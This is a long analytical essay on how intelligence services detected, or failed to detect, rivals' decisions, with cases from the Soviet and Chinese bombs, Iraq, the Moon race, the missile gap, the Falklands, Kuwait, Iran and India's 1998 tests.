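Roosevelt approved the American atomic bomb programme on 9 October 1941. Within about six months, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had inferred from scientific journals that such a programme was under way. Flyorov, who had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger, was serving as a lieutenant when he caught up with the foreign literature. According to Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must both be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union should start its own programme.

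According to the Russian site Nauka-Pobeda, Flyorov's decisive letter went to Sergei Kaftanov, an official of the State Defence Committee, which ran the Soviet war effort. Popular accounts often say that Stalin acted on Flyorov's letter to him. Flyorov wrote several letters, but according to the site, only Kaftanov and the physicist Igor Kurchatov are known to have confirmed getting theirs. Soviet agents also confirmed the Western work, and in 1943 the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

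Gaps in journals could not show Moscow how the bomb worked, so it needed agents to find out. The article *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* claims that the missing information came from an interview with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in November 1945. This overstates the interview's importance, because Soviet spies had been at work for years and the US government had already published an official account of the project.

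Flyorov was right that Western physicists were holding papers back, but they had started before the American government decided to build a bomb. Leo Szilard, one of the refugees, had been pressing colleagues to withhold papers since before the war, as Physics Today describes, and APS News (2024) recounts a 1946 statement asking for the release of research that physicists had withheld. A gap of two years in April 1942 must have begun in 1940, more than a year before Roosevelt's approval. The silence showed only that American physicists thought fission was dangerous. It also led Flyorov to the same conclusion about Germany as about the United States, though Germany was about to give its project low priority.

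A gap in publications is also informative only if papers on neighbouring subjects are still appearing. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains that after the war American analysts hoped to follow the Soviet programme through published papers. Open Soviet discussion of atomic energy had stopped when the Second World War began, and by March 1948 CIA officers were reporting that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out of the country, so analysts could learn little from the absence of papers on nuclear physics.

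### Stalin's bomb

According to Weapons and Warfare, on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the order for an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. Western governments knew almost from the start that he wanted one. In June 1945 British intelligence had reported that Nikolaus Riehl, of the firm that made uranium metal for Germany, had left Germany with six colleagues, and more specialists followed. In 1946 another German physicist, Adolf Krebs, reached western Berlin after a job interview with Riehl near Moscow and described a plant already producing uranium on an industrial scale.

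The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for estimating when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. On 31 October 1946 its analysts wrote that the bomb would be ready between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that it would be ready before 1953. Their July 1948 memorandum to President Harry Truman, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. Steury remarks that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate with more analysis.

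The analysts' main assumption was that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all of the richest known ores, which were at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. Since 1946 Western governments had also restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. The analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and did not know that the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

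Some evidence contradicted the surveys. From January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could extract uranium metal from its compounds, and there was no other plausible use for so much of it. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. That summer the informant supplied shipping papers for three railway cars bound for Riehl's plant.

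ORE's analysts noticed the contradiction, writing in June 1947 that the calcium seemed to imply two large reactors but that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium to run them. They resolved it by trusting their own estimate of the ore. But the officials in Moscow ordering the calcium knew how much uranium they had, and they were unlikely to buy a hundred times the American output to treat ore that did not exist. The order was therefore evidence about the reserves as well as the programme's priority.

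The same report gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a first bomb. The analysts assumed that the Soviet programme in June 1947 stood where the American one had stood in December 1942, when physicists started the first reactor in Chicago, and that it would then move at the American pace of two years and seven months from reactor to first test. But Soviet scientists had American secrets from spies, German specialists and published American reports, and they knew that a bomb would work. They might have been faster still. Kurchatov and his colleagues had planned to finish in two and a half years, in early 1948, but trouble with a reactor delayed them by eighteen months.

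Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who followed the programme, blamed the neglect of the calcium on hubris. Steury suggests that analysts trained as physicists and engineers were uncomfortable with reports from spies. He notes that ORE wrote about eighty estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the bomb. His claim that Heisenberg had been "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him weakens his case, because Goudsmit's findings contradict it. ORE's analysts correctly judged that Soviet moves in these years were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, but they misjudged Soviet capability. In the usual intelligence failure, analysts judge capability correctly and misjudge intention.

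An American monitoring network had been in routine operation only since that spring when the Soviet test took place. The White House announced the test on 23 September 1949. According to History News Network, the announcement surprised Soviet leaders, who had not known that the United States could detect a nuclear explosion. A month later, CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) attributed the Soviet programme's early success to the "top priority" it had received.

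### China's first test

China's nuclear programme was under way by 1957, when Moscow agreed to help it. American intelligence had followed it for several years before the first test, but with poor sources, according to Burr's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014). In July 1963, analysts correctly forecast a first test in late 1964 or 1965 if the Chinese met a normal number of difficulties (State Department, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63*, 1963).

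Thirteen months later, the analysts had much better photographs but made a less accurate estimate. Satellite images from early August 1964 showed a 325-foot tower in the desert at Lop Nor, surrounded by bunkers and instrument sites. In the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), a Special National Intelligence Estimate of 26 August, they concluded that this was a test site that could be ready in about two months. But they had found only one Chinese reactor making plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb. They thought it had probably started up early that year and would need at least another eighteen months to produce enough. On balance, they expected no test until after the end of 1964.

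The analysts admitted that it was "incongruous" to finish a test site without a bomb nearly ready. They explained this by noting that other Chinese projects had advanced unevenly, and that the Chinese might have started early because the site was so remote. Both explanations were reasonable, but the analysts had again given their own estimate of a rival's supplies more weight than evidence of its plans for them, even though the Chinese knew how much material they had.

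The government corrected itself just in time to warn the public. On 29 September Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, announced that China might explode a bomb "in the near future". Officials told reporters that it could happen within two days, according to Realtime1960s' *Rusk Predicts Nuclear Explosion by Communist China*. On 15 October a CIA memorandum formally withdrew the August judgment. Analysts had re-examined photographs of the reactor and found that its power lines were in place by March 1963, so it might have started much earlier than they had thought (Chamberlain, 1964, *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*). They now believed that a test could come at any time.

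China tested its bomb the next day. The bomb used uranium-235, the other possible fuel. The analysts had ruled that out for the near future in the same memorandum, because the Chinese plant that separated it looked unfinished.

### Iraq's hidden effort

In August 1990, the month it invaded Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon within a year. British intelligence described the programme in an assessment of 24 August 1995, which appears in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's report on Britain's role in the Iraq war. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the scientists planned to have a weapon by April 1991, using enriched uranium from the fuel of Iraq's reactors, which international inspectors were monitoring.

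Outsiders learned of this five years later, after Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan on 8 August 1995 and told UN inspectors about a nuclear project they did not know of. Iraq then admitted concealing the full extent of its programme. It claimed to have given up the crash effort for fear that the inspectors would notice. British analysts thought Iraq had not had enough material for a bomb, and doubted Kamil's reported claim that it had been three months from finishing one.

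The crash effort was part of a larger secret programme, which Iraqi officials said they had begun in response to Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor, according to Physics Today. If left alone, that programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*. It stayed largely hidden for a decade, until international inspectors uncovered most of it after the Gulf War of 1991, including sites that the coalition's bombers had not known about or targeted.

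The crash effort was even harder to detect, because it used fuel the Iraqis already had and required no new mine or reactor. In July 1991 the Iraqi foreign minister wrote to the United Nations that the programme had been peaceful. He complained of "deliberate alarmism", according to the Iraq Inquiry, and cited a warning by President George H. W. Bush in November 1990 that Iraq would have a nuclear weapon within two months. If Bush said that, he was wrong about the date, but by then Iraq was three months into an attempt to build one.

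### The race to the Moon

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon. A month earlier, American analysts had estimated that the Soviet Union could do so in about 1969 at the earliest, though they had no evidence that it was trying. The first part of The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs* shows that there was no Soviet effort to detect. Khrushchev did not respond to Kennedy's speech, and Soviet space officials argued about their goals for three years.

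On 25 April 1963 Sherman Kent's board conceded that it could not state conclusively that a race was on, but it still put the chances of a Soviet attempt at "better than even". The Black Vault's *Soviet Intentions Concerning Manned Lunar Landing, 25 April 1963* reproduces the memorandum. In July the British astronomer Bernard Lovell returned from Moscow and told NASA that, according to the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Soviet Union had rejected a landing, at least for the time being. This was true, but American officials could not check it.

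Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst, wrote a paper that summer that found no evidence of a Soviet lunar programme. His superiors did not publish it, and they turned down a second version in 1964. Stevens suspected that Albert Wheelon, who headed the agency's science directorate, wanted to protect NASA, whose head was telling people that the Soviets were racing. Wheelon replied that he would not have hesitated to undercut NASA, but that a paper with such consequences needed firmer evidence. Stevens accepted that his evidence was thin, and thought he had looked too hard for a Soviet equivalent of the long series of public steps that NASA was taking. In the summer of 1964 Khrushchev secretly approved a landing, so the second version would have been out of date almost as soon as it was published.

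The most visible evidence came before the Soviet decision to attempt a Moon landing. From the spring of 1963, satellites photographed new construction at the Soviet launch site in Kazakhstan, and by April 1964 analysts had identified it as a launch complex unlike any other there. Soviet engineers wanted a very large rocket for several purposes, including a Moon landing. Stevens thought a space station was the more likely aim.

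American analysts were soon right about the pace of the Soviet lunar programme, even while they doubted its purpose. In September 1965 Kent drafted a reply to NASA judging that the Soviets were not competing with Apollo, the American landing programme, on the same schedule. That autumn a panel of experts wrote that if there was a Soviet lunar programme, it was "from 0 to 18 months behind". The Space Review's *Inconstant Moon* calls this remarkably accurate, which is generous, since the range allowed for a tie and the Soviets never landed.

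Analysts became more certain that the Soviet Union was aiming for a Moon landing as the hardware appeared. In October 1967 the CIA called a landing the "most likely focus" of Soviet efforts over the next five years, and by the spring of 1968 a satellite had photographed a rocket nearly 100 metres tall on the pad. In June 1969, a month before Apollo 11 landed, the agencies dropped their doubts about the programme's existence, judged a Soviet landing unlikely before 1972, and reported no sign of major technical difficulties. The rocket had exploded on its first flight in February, and nobody in the West had noticed, according to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*. A second one blew up at the launch pad in July, and photographic interpreters found the damage in August.

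Soviet officials then denied for nearly twenty years that they had raced to the Moon. Many Western journalists believed them until the Soviet press published the details, according to *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Comparing the delays

The table gives the interval between each decision and the point at which a rival first drew the right conclusion from it.

| Programme | Decision | First detection | Main estimate | Outcome | Lag |
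|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | June 1942, against expansion | End of 1943, by the British | US, February 1944: probably a race | No bomb; Alsos reached this conclusion in November 1944 | 18 months for the British, 29 for Alsos |
| American bomb | October 1941 | April 1942, by Flyorov; agents confirmed it by 1943 | Flyorov: the West and Germany are both building one | First used August 1945 | 6 months |
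| Soviet bomb | August 1945 | June 1945, when German specialists moved east | Most probably mid-1953 | Tested August 1949 | 14 months at most |
| Chinese bomb | By 1957 | Some years before the test | August 1964: not before 1965 | Tested October 1964 | Unclear |
| Iraqi crash effort | August 1990 | August 1995, from a defector | None | Unfinished in 1991 | 5 years |
| Soviet Moon landing | Summer 1964 | Construction seen from spring 1963 | 1965: not competitive with Apollo | No landing | 3 years to a probable judgment, 5 to a firm one |

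It was easiest to tell whether a programme existed when the rival needed big plants and analysts were already looking for them. By October 1946 the CIA assumed that Stalin wanted a bomb. It was hardest to tell in Iraq, where the government hid its plants and then changed its plans without building anything new, and in Germany, which had no serious bomb programme.

Intelligence services were worse at judging how much priority a programme had. The Americans overestimated the priority of Germany's bomb programme for about two years and missed the priority of Iraq's altogether. The calcium gave ORE a direct measure of the priority Stalin gave his programme, but ORE did not use it. Services did better with the Soviet Moon programme, because a launch site takes years to build and satellites could track the pace of the work. In 1969 analysts observed that the work showed no sign of urgency. A crash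 programme differs from ordinary research in its priority, so a service that knows only that a project exists does not yet know whether there is a race.

Both the Soviet Union and China tested their first atomic bombs earlier than analysts expected. The analysts had based their estimates on the known supply of the scarcest material, but each country had sources they had not found. This method is biased towards late dates, because a missed source can only bring the test forward.

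### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American analysts made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, more than a year before the first fully successful American test, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". In 1958 the analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 of these missiles by 1959 and 500 by 1962, according to The Living Moon's *What did the CIA know*. Politicians and the press called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, recalled working seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He and his colleagues felt they were working to save the world. He and another young analyst did not join the pension scheme because they did not expect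 to live long enough to collect.

In 1961, as Ellsberg remembered it, a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. Ellsberg believed that Soviet factories could have made many more, but according to *Are you really in a race?*, which draws on his memoir, Moscow had decided in 1958 not to build up its force. The forecasters had estimated roughly what the Soviet Union could build and assumed that it would do so, as Compton had assumed about Germany.

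The forecast of 500 was a national estimate, and Ellsberg attributed the high numbers to both the CIA and the Air Force. The Space Review argues that satellite photographs proved the CIA right and only the Air Force wrong, which may be true of the CIA's later figures. The agencies had already made a similar error with bombers. Between 1954 and 1957 they forecast hundreds of long-range Soviet aircraft, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. The Soviet Union had 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956 and produced 93 in all.

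The essay argues that the missile scare brought forward mass deployment of such missiles by about five years, and that fear of a German bomb brought forward nuclear weapons by perhaps a decade. It presents this as a warning to people who think they are in a race for AGI. Nobody can check these figures, and the second depends on how the United States would have behaved without a world war. Its advice to find out whether the other side is racing is sound, but Groves had that information about Germany in January 1944 and carried on.

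The Soviet Union made the same mistake with biological weapons. President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American programme in November 1969 and had the stocks destroyed. Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and they built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly in response to an American programme that had already ended.

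## When the rival has not yet decided

When CIA analysts tried to estimate when Stalin would have an atomic bomb, he had already signed the order and officials in Moscow knew the plan. The information existed, but the analysts didn't have it. Other questions about a rival have no answer yet because its leaders have not decided. If leaders often decide late, intelligence services deserve less blame for surprise than they usually get.

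### Puzzles and mysteries

In his defence of the Cuban estimate, Kent distinguished things that are "knowable but happen to be unknown to us" from things that "are not known to anyone at all". The number of Soviet Bison bombers was of the first kind, since some Soviet official knew it exactly while the CIA and the US Air Force were still arguing about it. What the Soviet Union would do in Cuba the following year was of the second kind. Soviet leaders might have agreed to "go planless" for six or eighteen months, or they might decide now and drastically change the decision later. To show how plans change, Kent suggested asking someone about next year's holiday, writing down the answer, and asking again a year later.

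By this test the missiles of 1962 were knowable, although the estimate treated further Soviet deliveries as a choice that Washington could still influence.

Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, popularised the distinction between puzzles and mysteries in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. A puzzle, such as the number of Soviet missiles, has an answer, and more information helps to find it. The answer to a mystery depends on future interactions among many factors, so an analyst can only identify the important ones and consider how they have behaved before. Treverton thinks US agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons of mass destruction because they treated the question as a puzzle. If they had thought about Saddam Hussein's fears, they might have asked whether he was trying to frighten his neighbours by boasting of weapons he did not have.

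This was good advice, but Iraq's weapons are a poor example of a mystery, because Iraq either had them or did not, whatever happened later. Treverton also calls the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 a mystery until the hijackers boarded their aircraft, although they had already made the plan. In effect, he recommends that analysts think about motives as well as collect facts, which helps with both kinds of question. Kent's version of the distinction is better for judging surprises, because it depends only on whether anyone had decided.

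### The Falklands, 1982

On 2 April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that it had long claimed. A committee under Lord Franks investigated whether the British government should have foreseen the attack. Its report, *Falkland Islands Review* (Franks, Barber and colleagues, 1983), concluded that Argentina's ruling military junta had decided to invade "at a very late date". The committee thought the order had probably gone out on 31 March or 1 April, and that the government "not only did not, but could not" have had earlier warning.

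The junta's minutes, which Argentina declassified in 2013, give an earlier date. On 23 March it approved a campaign plan, named the operation Azul (Blue) and told the foreign minister to prolong his talks with the British ambassador, according to the Argentine Military Committee's *Reunión del Comité Militar* (1982). The committee's *Meeting of the Military Committee* (1982) records that on the evening of 26 March the junta ordered the invasion for the night of 1 April, with 2 and 3 April as reserve dates, and told the foreign minister to delay his reply to the ambassador and offer nothing. The junta had until 6 p.m. on 31 March to suspend the operation.

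Britain could have discovered Argentina's decision to invade for five days, but did so only on the evening of 31 March, when intelligence arrived that Argentina had set a time early on 2 April for action. Even the next morning, British analysts circulated an assessment that no intelligence suggested a decision to invade, although they could see that the Argentine fleet would be in position to land by the middle of the following day.

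The committee's "could not" is too strong, but its members did not have the minutes. The committee calculated that nuclear-powered submarines needed about two weeks to reach the islands and surface ships about three, so Britain would have had to send a force by roughly 5 March to deter the landing. Learning of the junta's decision on 26 March would have been three weeks too late for that. The committee also thought that violent protests in Buenos Aires on the night of 30 March had contributed to the decision. The minutes show that the protests came after the order, so at most they discouraged the junta from suspending it.

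### Kuwait, 1990

In July 1990 Saddam Hussein accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of stealing from Iraq by pumping more oil than their quotas allowed, and demanded that they cut production to raise the price to $20 a barrel. By 25 July he had more than 100,000 troops at the Kuwaiti border, according to Al-Monitor (2015). Diplomats and most analysts thought he was pressuring Kuwait to pay, but he invaded on 2 August.

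CIA analysts had judged for a year that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. Doug MacEachin, who later ran the agency's analysis, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Dumb Intelligence*) that the analysts thought Iraq's army had suffered too much damage in the war with Iran. So many of them shared this assumption that they rarely examined it. CIA director Robert Gates acknowledges in the Los Angeles Times' *Why the U.S. Didn't Know* that intelligence agencies badly misread Iraq's intentions.

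A US Air Force chronology published by GulfLINK (1996) records that US intelligence told the administration on 27 or 28 July 1990 that Iraq might invade, and that Iraq switched on its air defence radars on the 29th. Around 30 July Pat Lang, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that Iraq's force was "disproportionate to the task at hand, if it is to bluff", and concluded that Saddam intended to use it. Bob Woodward's *The Commanders* reports that General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regarded this as Lang's personal opinion. Powell noted that Iraq still lacked the munitions, communications and air support for an attack. These were sensible things to check, but they would also be missing until the last few days if a leader decided late or told his army late.

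It is unclear whether Saddam had decided to invade Kuwait by July 1990. His troops would have looked much the same whether he meant to extort money, meant to invade, or was waiting to see what Kuwait offered. On 27 July the oil-exporting states set a target of $21 a barrel, above the price he had demanded, and he invaded six days later, which suggests that the public demand was not what mattered most to him.

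*The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) argues that Saddam had a different motive: he feared what the United States and Israel would do during the roughly five years of American dominance he expected the Soviet retreat to bring. If so, smaller concessions might never have satisfied him. He could have been undecided about the date while holding an aim that ruled out most peaceful outcomes, and analysts could have studied that aim long before he gave an order.

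American officials may also have influenced Saddam's choice. On 24 July a State Department spokeswoman said that Washington had no defence treaty with Kuwait, and two days before the invasion another official told Congress the same thing. MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991) reports that Lee Hamilton, who chaired the committee holding the hearing, blamed the second official for not sending Iraq a firm signal. Both statements were true, and nobody can show that a threat would have stopped him. But analysts who expected Saddam's decision to depend on the American response had a reason to tell the State Department.

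### Iran's nuclear option

Iran is the longest-running case of a state with a nuclear option, meaning that it could build a weapon fairly quickly but has not chosen to. In a 2007 estimate, US agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, but said they did not know whether it then intended to develop a bomb. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. By June Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Bombs normally use about 90 per cent, and getting there from 60 takes little time.

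When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within months. American officials still said they saw no sign that Iran had decided to build one. On 22 June the United States nevertheless bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, including the buried enrichment plant at Fordow.

The United States and Israel disagreed about whether secret weapons work was under way, a factual question that could be answered. They also disagreed about how to treat a rival that has not decided to build a bomb but could act quickly once it does. The American judgment was reassuring only if the agencies would detect a decision soon enough to respond, and they would have less time as Iran got closer to a bomb. But Israel could not show that Khamenei would ever have given the order to build one,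 and the strikes made it impossible to find out.

That June, American officials also told reporters that Iranian leaders would probably move towards a bomb if the United States attacked Fordow or if Israel killed Khamenei. The United States attacked Fordow within days. Nine months later Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told senators that Iran had been trying to recover from "severe damage" to its nuclear infrastructure and had refused inspectors access to key sites. Her written testimony differed, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026), and Asianet Newsable reported that the agencies did not think Iran was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This is a weak test of the forecast, because Iranian leaders may have wanted a bomb more after the attack on Fordow but been less able to make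 one.

By then the United States was fighting Iran again, in Operation Epic Fury, and President Donald Trump had said that Tehran was weeks from a weapon. His top counterterrorism official resigned on 17 March, saying there had been no imminent threat, according to ABC News (2026). Gabbard declined to say whether there had been one, according to Fox News' *Gabbard defers to Trump on 'imminent threat'*. "Imminent" can mean that a rival has decided to act soon, which is a question for intelligence, or that it could act before anyone stopped it, which also depends on how much risk a president will accept. A rival that has not decided may be an imminent threat in the second sense.

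### What exists before the decision

Intelligence officers can argue that "they had not decided" is often a poor excuse for failing to warn. Well before they give an order, leaders usually have aims, plans and conditions for acting, and outsiders can learn about all three.

| | Aim | Preparation | Condition for acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falklands | Sovereignty over the islands | Secret planning from January 1982 | Talks fail to deliver sovereignty by January 1983 | 26 March 1982 |
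| Kuwait | More oil revenue; perhaps security against the US and Israel | Over 100,000 troops at the border by 25 July 1990 | In public, that Kuwait and the Emirates keep overproducing | Date uncertain |
| Iran | At least the ability to build a bomb | Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | According to US officials, an attack on Fordow or the killing of Khamenei | None that US agencies had reported |

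The Falklands case best supports this reply. Every Argentine government since 1965 had made recovering the islands a major aim. In the last days of 1981 the head of the navy ordered an invasion plan. *The Year of the Malvinas* (Malvinas is the Argentine name for the islands) describes force as a back-up if new talks failed, and says the junta was determined to recover the islands before January 1983, the 150th anniversary of the British takeover. The planning group wrote its papers by hand for secrecy, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Malvinas Special Commission files* (2022). The deadline was much less secret. On 27 January 1982 Argentina asked Britain for a year of talks ending in recognition of its sovereignty, and on 1 March it claimed the right to choose another procedure if the talks did not work.

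Aims and plans are still weak guides to timing. Argentina had wanted the Falkland Islands throughout the previous seventeen years without invading. The British Foreign Office knew that earlier threats had come to little. It expected Argentina to begin with diplomatic and economic pressure, such as cutting the islands' air service, and to take no military action before the second half of the year. Franks and colleagues called this a misjudgment but blamed nobody for it. An analyst gains most from learning the condition under which a rival would act, because it indicates which events should change the forecast.

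### Writing the estimate as a conditional

In July 1981 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's intelligence assessments, made a conditional estimate of what Argentina would do about the Falkland Islands. It judged that Argentina would prefer to get the islands peacefully, but that if it concluded there was no hope of this, there was "a high risk" that it would turn to force, perhaps swiftly and without warning. In that case, the committee could not rule out a full-scale invasion.

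Some invented figures show what the form adds. Suppose that in July 1981 the chance of Argentina giving up on the talks in the coming months was 20 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of an invasion was 50 per cent if it gave up and 2 per cent if it did not:

P(invasion) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 ≈ 0.12

An analyst who reports only the result will call an invasion unlikely. Now suppose that by March 1982 the chance that Argentina had given up was 80 per cent:

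P(invasion) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.40

The analyst has learned that the condition is closer to being met, but nothing new about the junta's willingness to fight. The separate figures also show ministers two ways to lower the risk of invasion, which a single forecast of 40 per cent would not. A serious offer on sovereignty would reduce the 0.8. A submarine that Argentina knew about might reduce the 0.5, and if that figure fell to 0.1, the chance of invasion would fall to about 8 per cent.

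The British estimate was right, but nobody made good use of it. Officials considered updating it at least four times between November 1981 and March 1982, but kept concluding that nothing important had changed, even after Argentina set its deadline. They finally began a new assessment in March, timed for a ministers' meeting on the 16th that never took place.

The British government was itself making the condition more likely. In September 1981 Lord Carrington, the foreign secretary, decided against a campaign to persuade the islanders to accept a compromise. He wrote that there was little to do beyond keeping "some sort of negotiation going". Britain had also announced the withdrawal of HMS Endurance, its one regular warship in the area, which the junta took as a sign that Britain was leaving, according to War on the Rocks' *New Revelations from Argentina’s Falklands Campaign*. Franks and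 colleagues doubted that the intelligence staff had given enough weight to how such actions looked from Buenos Aires. Analysts who study foreign governments may not see assessing their own as part of their job, but a conditional estimate about a rival often requires it.

Conditional forecasts also have weaknesses. "If Argentina concludes that there is no hope" refers to a state of mind, so the analysts needed to name events that would reveal it, such as a deadline or an ultimatum. An author can also use the "if" to avoid being judged, because nobody can mark the forecast wrong when the condition never occurs. Some conditionals concern only capability. Gabbard told senators in 2026 that Iran could begin to develop a long-range missile before 2035 "should Tehran attempt to pursue that capability", which doesn't indicate whether it would. Her forecast that a surviving hostile regime would probably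 spend years rebuilding its missile and drone forces is more useful because it predicts a choice.

### Decisions that leaders take back

Leaders can change their minds even after a firm decision to attack. In 1978 Argentina's military government nearly went to war with Chile over three islands in the Beagle Channel, then accepted a mediator appointed by the Pope. An agent who had reported shortly beforehand that war was certain would have been wrong, however good his access. Japan's carriers sailed for Hawaii in 1941 with orders to turn back if talks with the United States succeeded, and Putin may have kept his options open until weeks before he invaded Ukraine. A report that a rival has decided to attack should therefore raise the estimated probability of an attack a great deal, but not to certainty.

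Because decisions can be reversed, warning is useful even when it comes too late to send ships. The junta expected the United States to tolerate the seizure of the islands and Britain to negotiate afterwards, and it had no plan for a British military response. It might have reconsidered if Washington had made clear in time that the United States would not tolerate the seizure. Just before nine in the evening on 31 March, London time, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, asked President Reagan to intervene. The junta's deadline for suspending the operation was about an hour or less away. Late on 1 April, US secretary of state Alexander Haig warned the Argentine ambassador that Washington would side with Britain. When Reagan telephoned that evening, Galtieri at first refused to take the call.

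## Mirror imaging and the other causes compared

Argentina and Britain each misjudged what the other would decide over the Falklands in 1982. Former analysts often blame such mistakes on mirror imaging. The term covers three errors, and an analyst needs different evidence to catch each one.

### Three errors under one name

Suppose a rival is considering a gamble worth 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while doing nothing is worth 50. An analyst who puts the chance of success at 30 per cent values the gamble at 30 and expects the rival to do nothing, but the rival gambles.

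The analyst may have assumed that the rival shared his values. If the rival's leaders value the present situation at only 20, the gamble is the better choice even at the analyst's odds. He may instead have assumed that they shared his estimate of the odds. If they believe the chance of success is 70 per cent, the gamble looks worth 70 to them. Or he may have assumed that they make decisions the way he does. A leader who has promised the step to his voters, or who listens only to people who agree with him, may never compare the gamble with the present situation.

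Analysts learn about a rival's values mainly from its diplomacy and domestic politics. To learn what odds its leaders give to different outcomes, they usually need the leaders' plans or private conversations. They can learn how the leaders decide from who takes part in the discussions and whom the top leader has overruled before.

In the essay that Bruce reprints, the CIA veteran Jack Davis explains why experienced analysts make these errors. They study a leader's speeches, biography and past decisions for years, and this is usually good enough. But they fill any remaining gaps with what would make sense to "American-trained rationalists" like themselves.

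Expecting a rival to keep behaving as it has is a different mistake from mirror imaging, because the analyst reasons from the rival's past instead of his own outlook. In lectures after he retired, Sherman Kent listed three Soviet moves that American intelligence had misread: the approach to Egypt in 1955, the split with China, and the missiles in Cuba. According to Davis, in *Sherman Kent’s Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, Kent thought that each estimate had assumed well-known Soviet policy would continue. The misreading of the split with China also involved mirror imaging. Kent noted that the alliance had seemed, "to us at least", to benefit both sides greatly.

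### India's nuclear tests, 1998

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 and did not test again until 11 May 1998, when it began a new series. US intelligence gave no warning. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that had taken office in March at the head of a coalition, had publicly promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons" (Best 1998, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*). Yet a CIA paper of 13 April barely discussed the nuclear question and suggested that no change of policy was imminent (Richelson 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*). When American officials raised the subject that spring, Indian leaders said they were reviewing their security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty.

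The CIA's director, George Tenet, gave the retired admiral David Jeremiah ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report remained classified, but he described his conclusions to reporters on 2 June. He said that intelligence officers and policymakers had both assumed that the BJP "would behave as we behave". In their experience, politicians drop some campaign promises once they see the difficulties of office. They also could not see why India would sacrifice economic benefits by testing. Washington had therefore assumed that India shared both its values and its way of making decisions. Jeremiah thought the BJP was in a hurry because its previous government, in 1996, had lasted less than a fortnight.

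Fair (2005), in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, puts more weight on values. American officials believed that sanctions and the prospect of better relations gave India too much to lose by testing. For India, however, not testing was becoming riskier. Indian scientists thought the 1974 device inadequate for a reliable weapon, and international rules were tightening. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995, and many Indian officials treated September 1999, when the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was due for review, as a deadline. They had reason to test while they still could, much as Japan's leaders in 1941 wanted to fight before the naval balance turned against them. The American officials whom Fair interviewed in early 1999 acknowledged India's anxiety about the review, but all of them played it down. Fair thinks that a different Indian government might have tested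 too.

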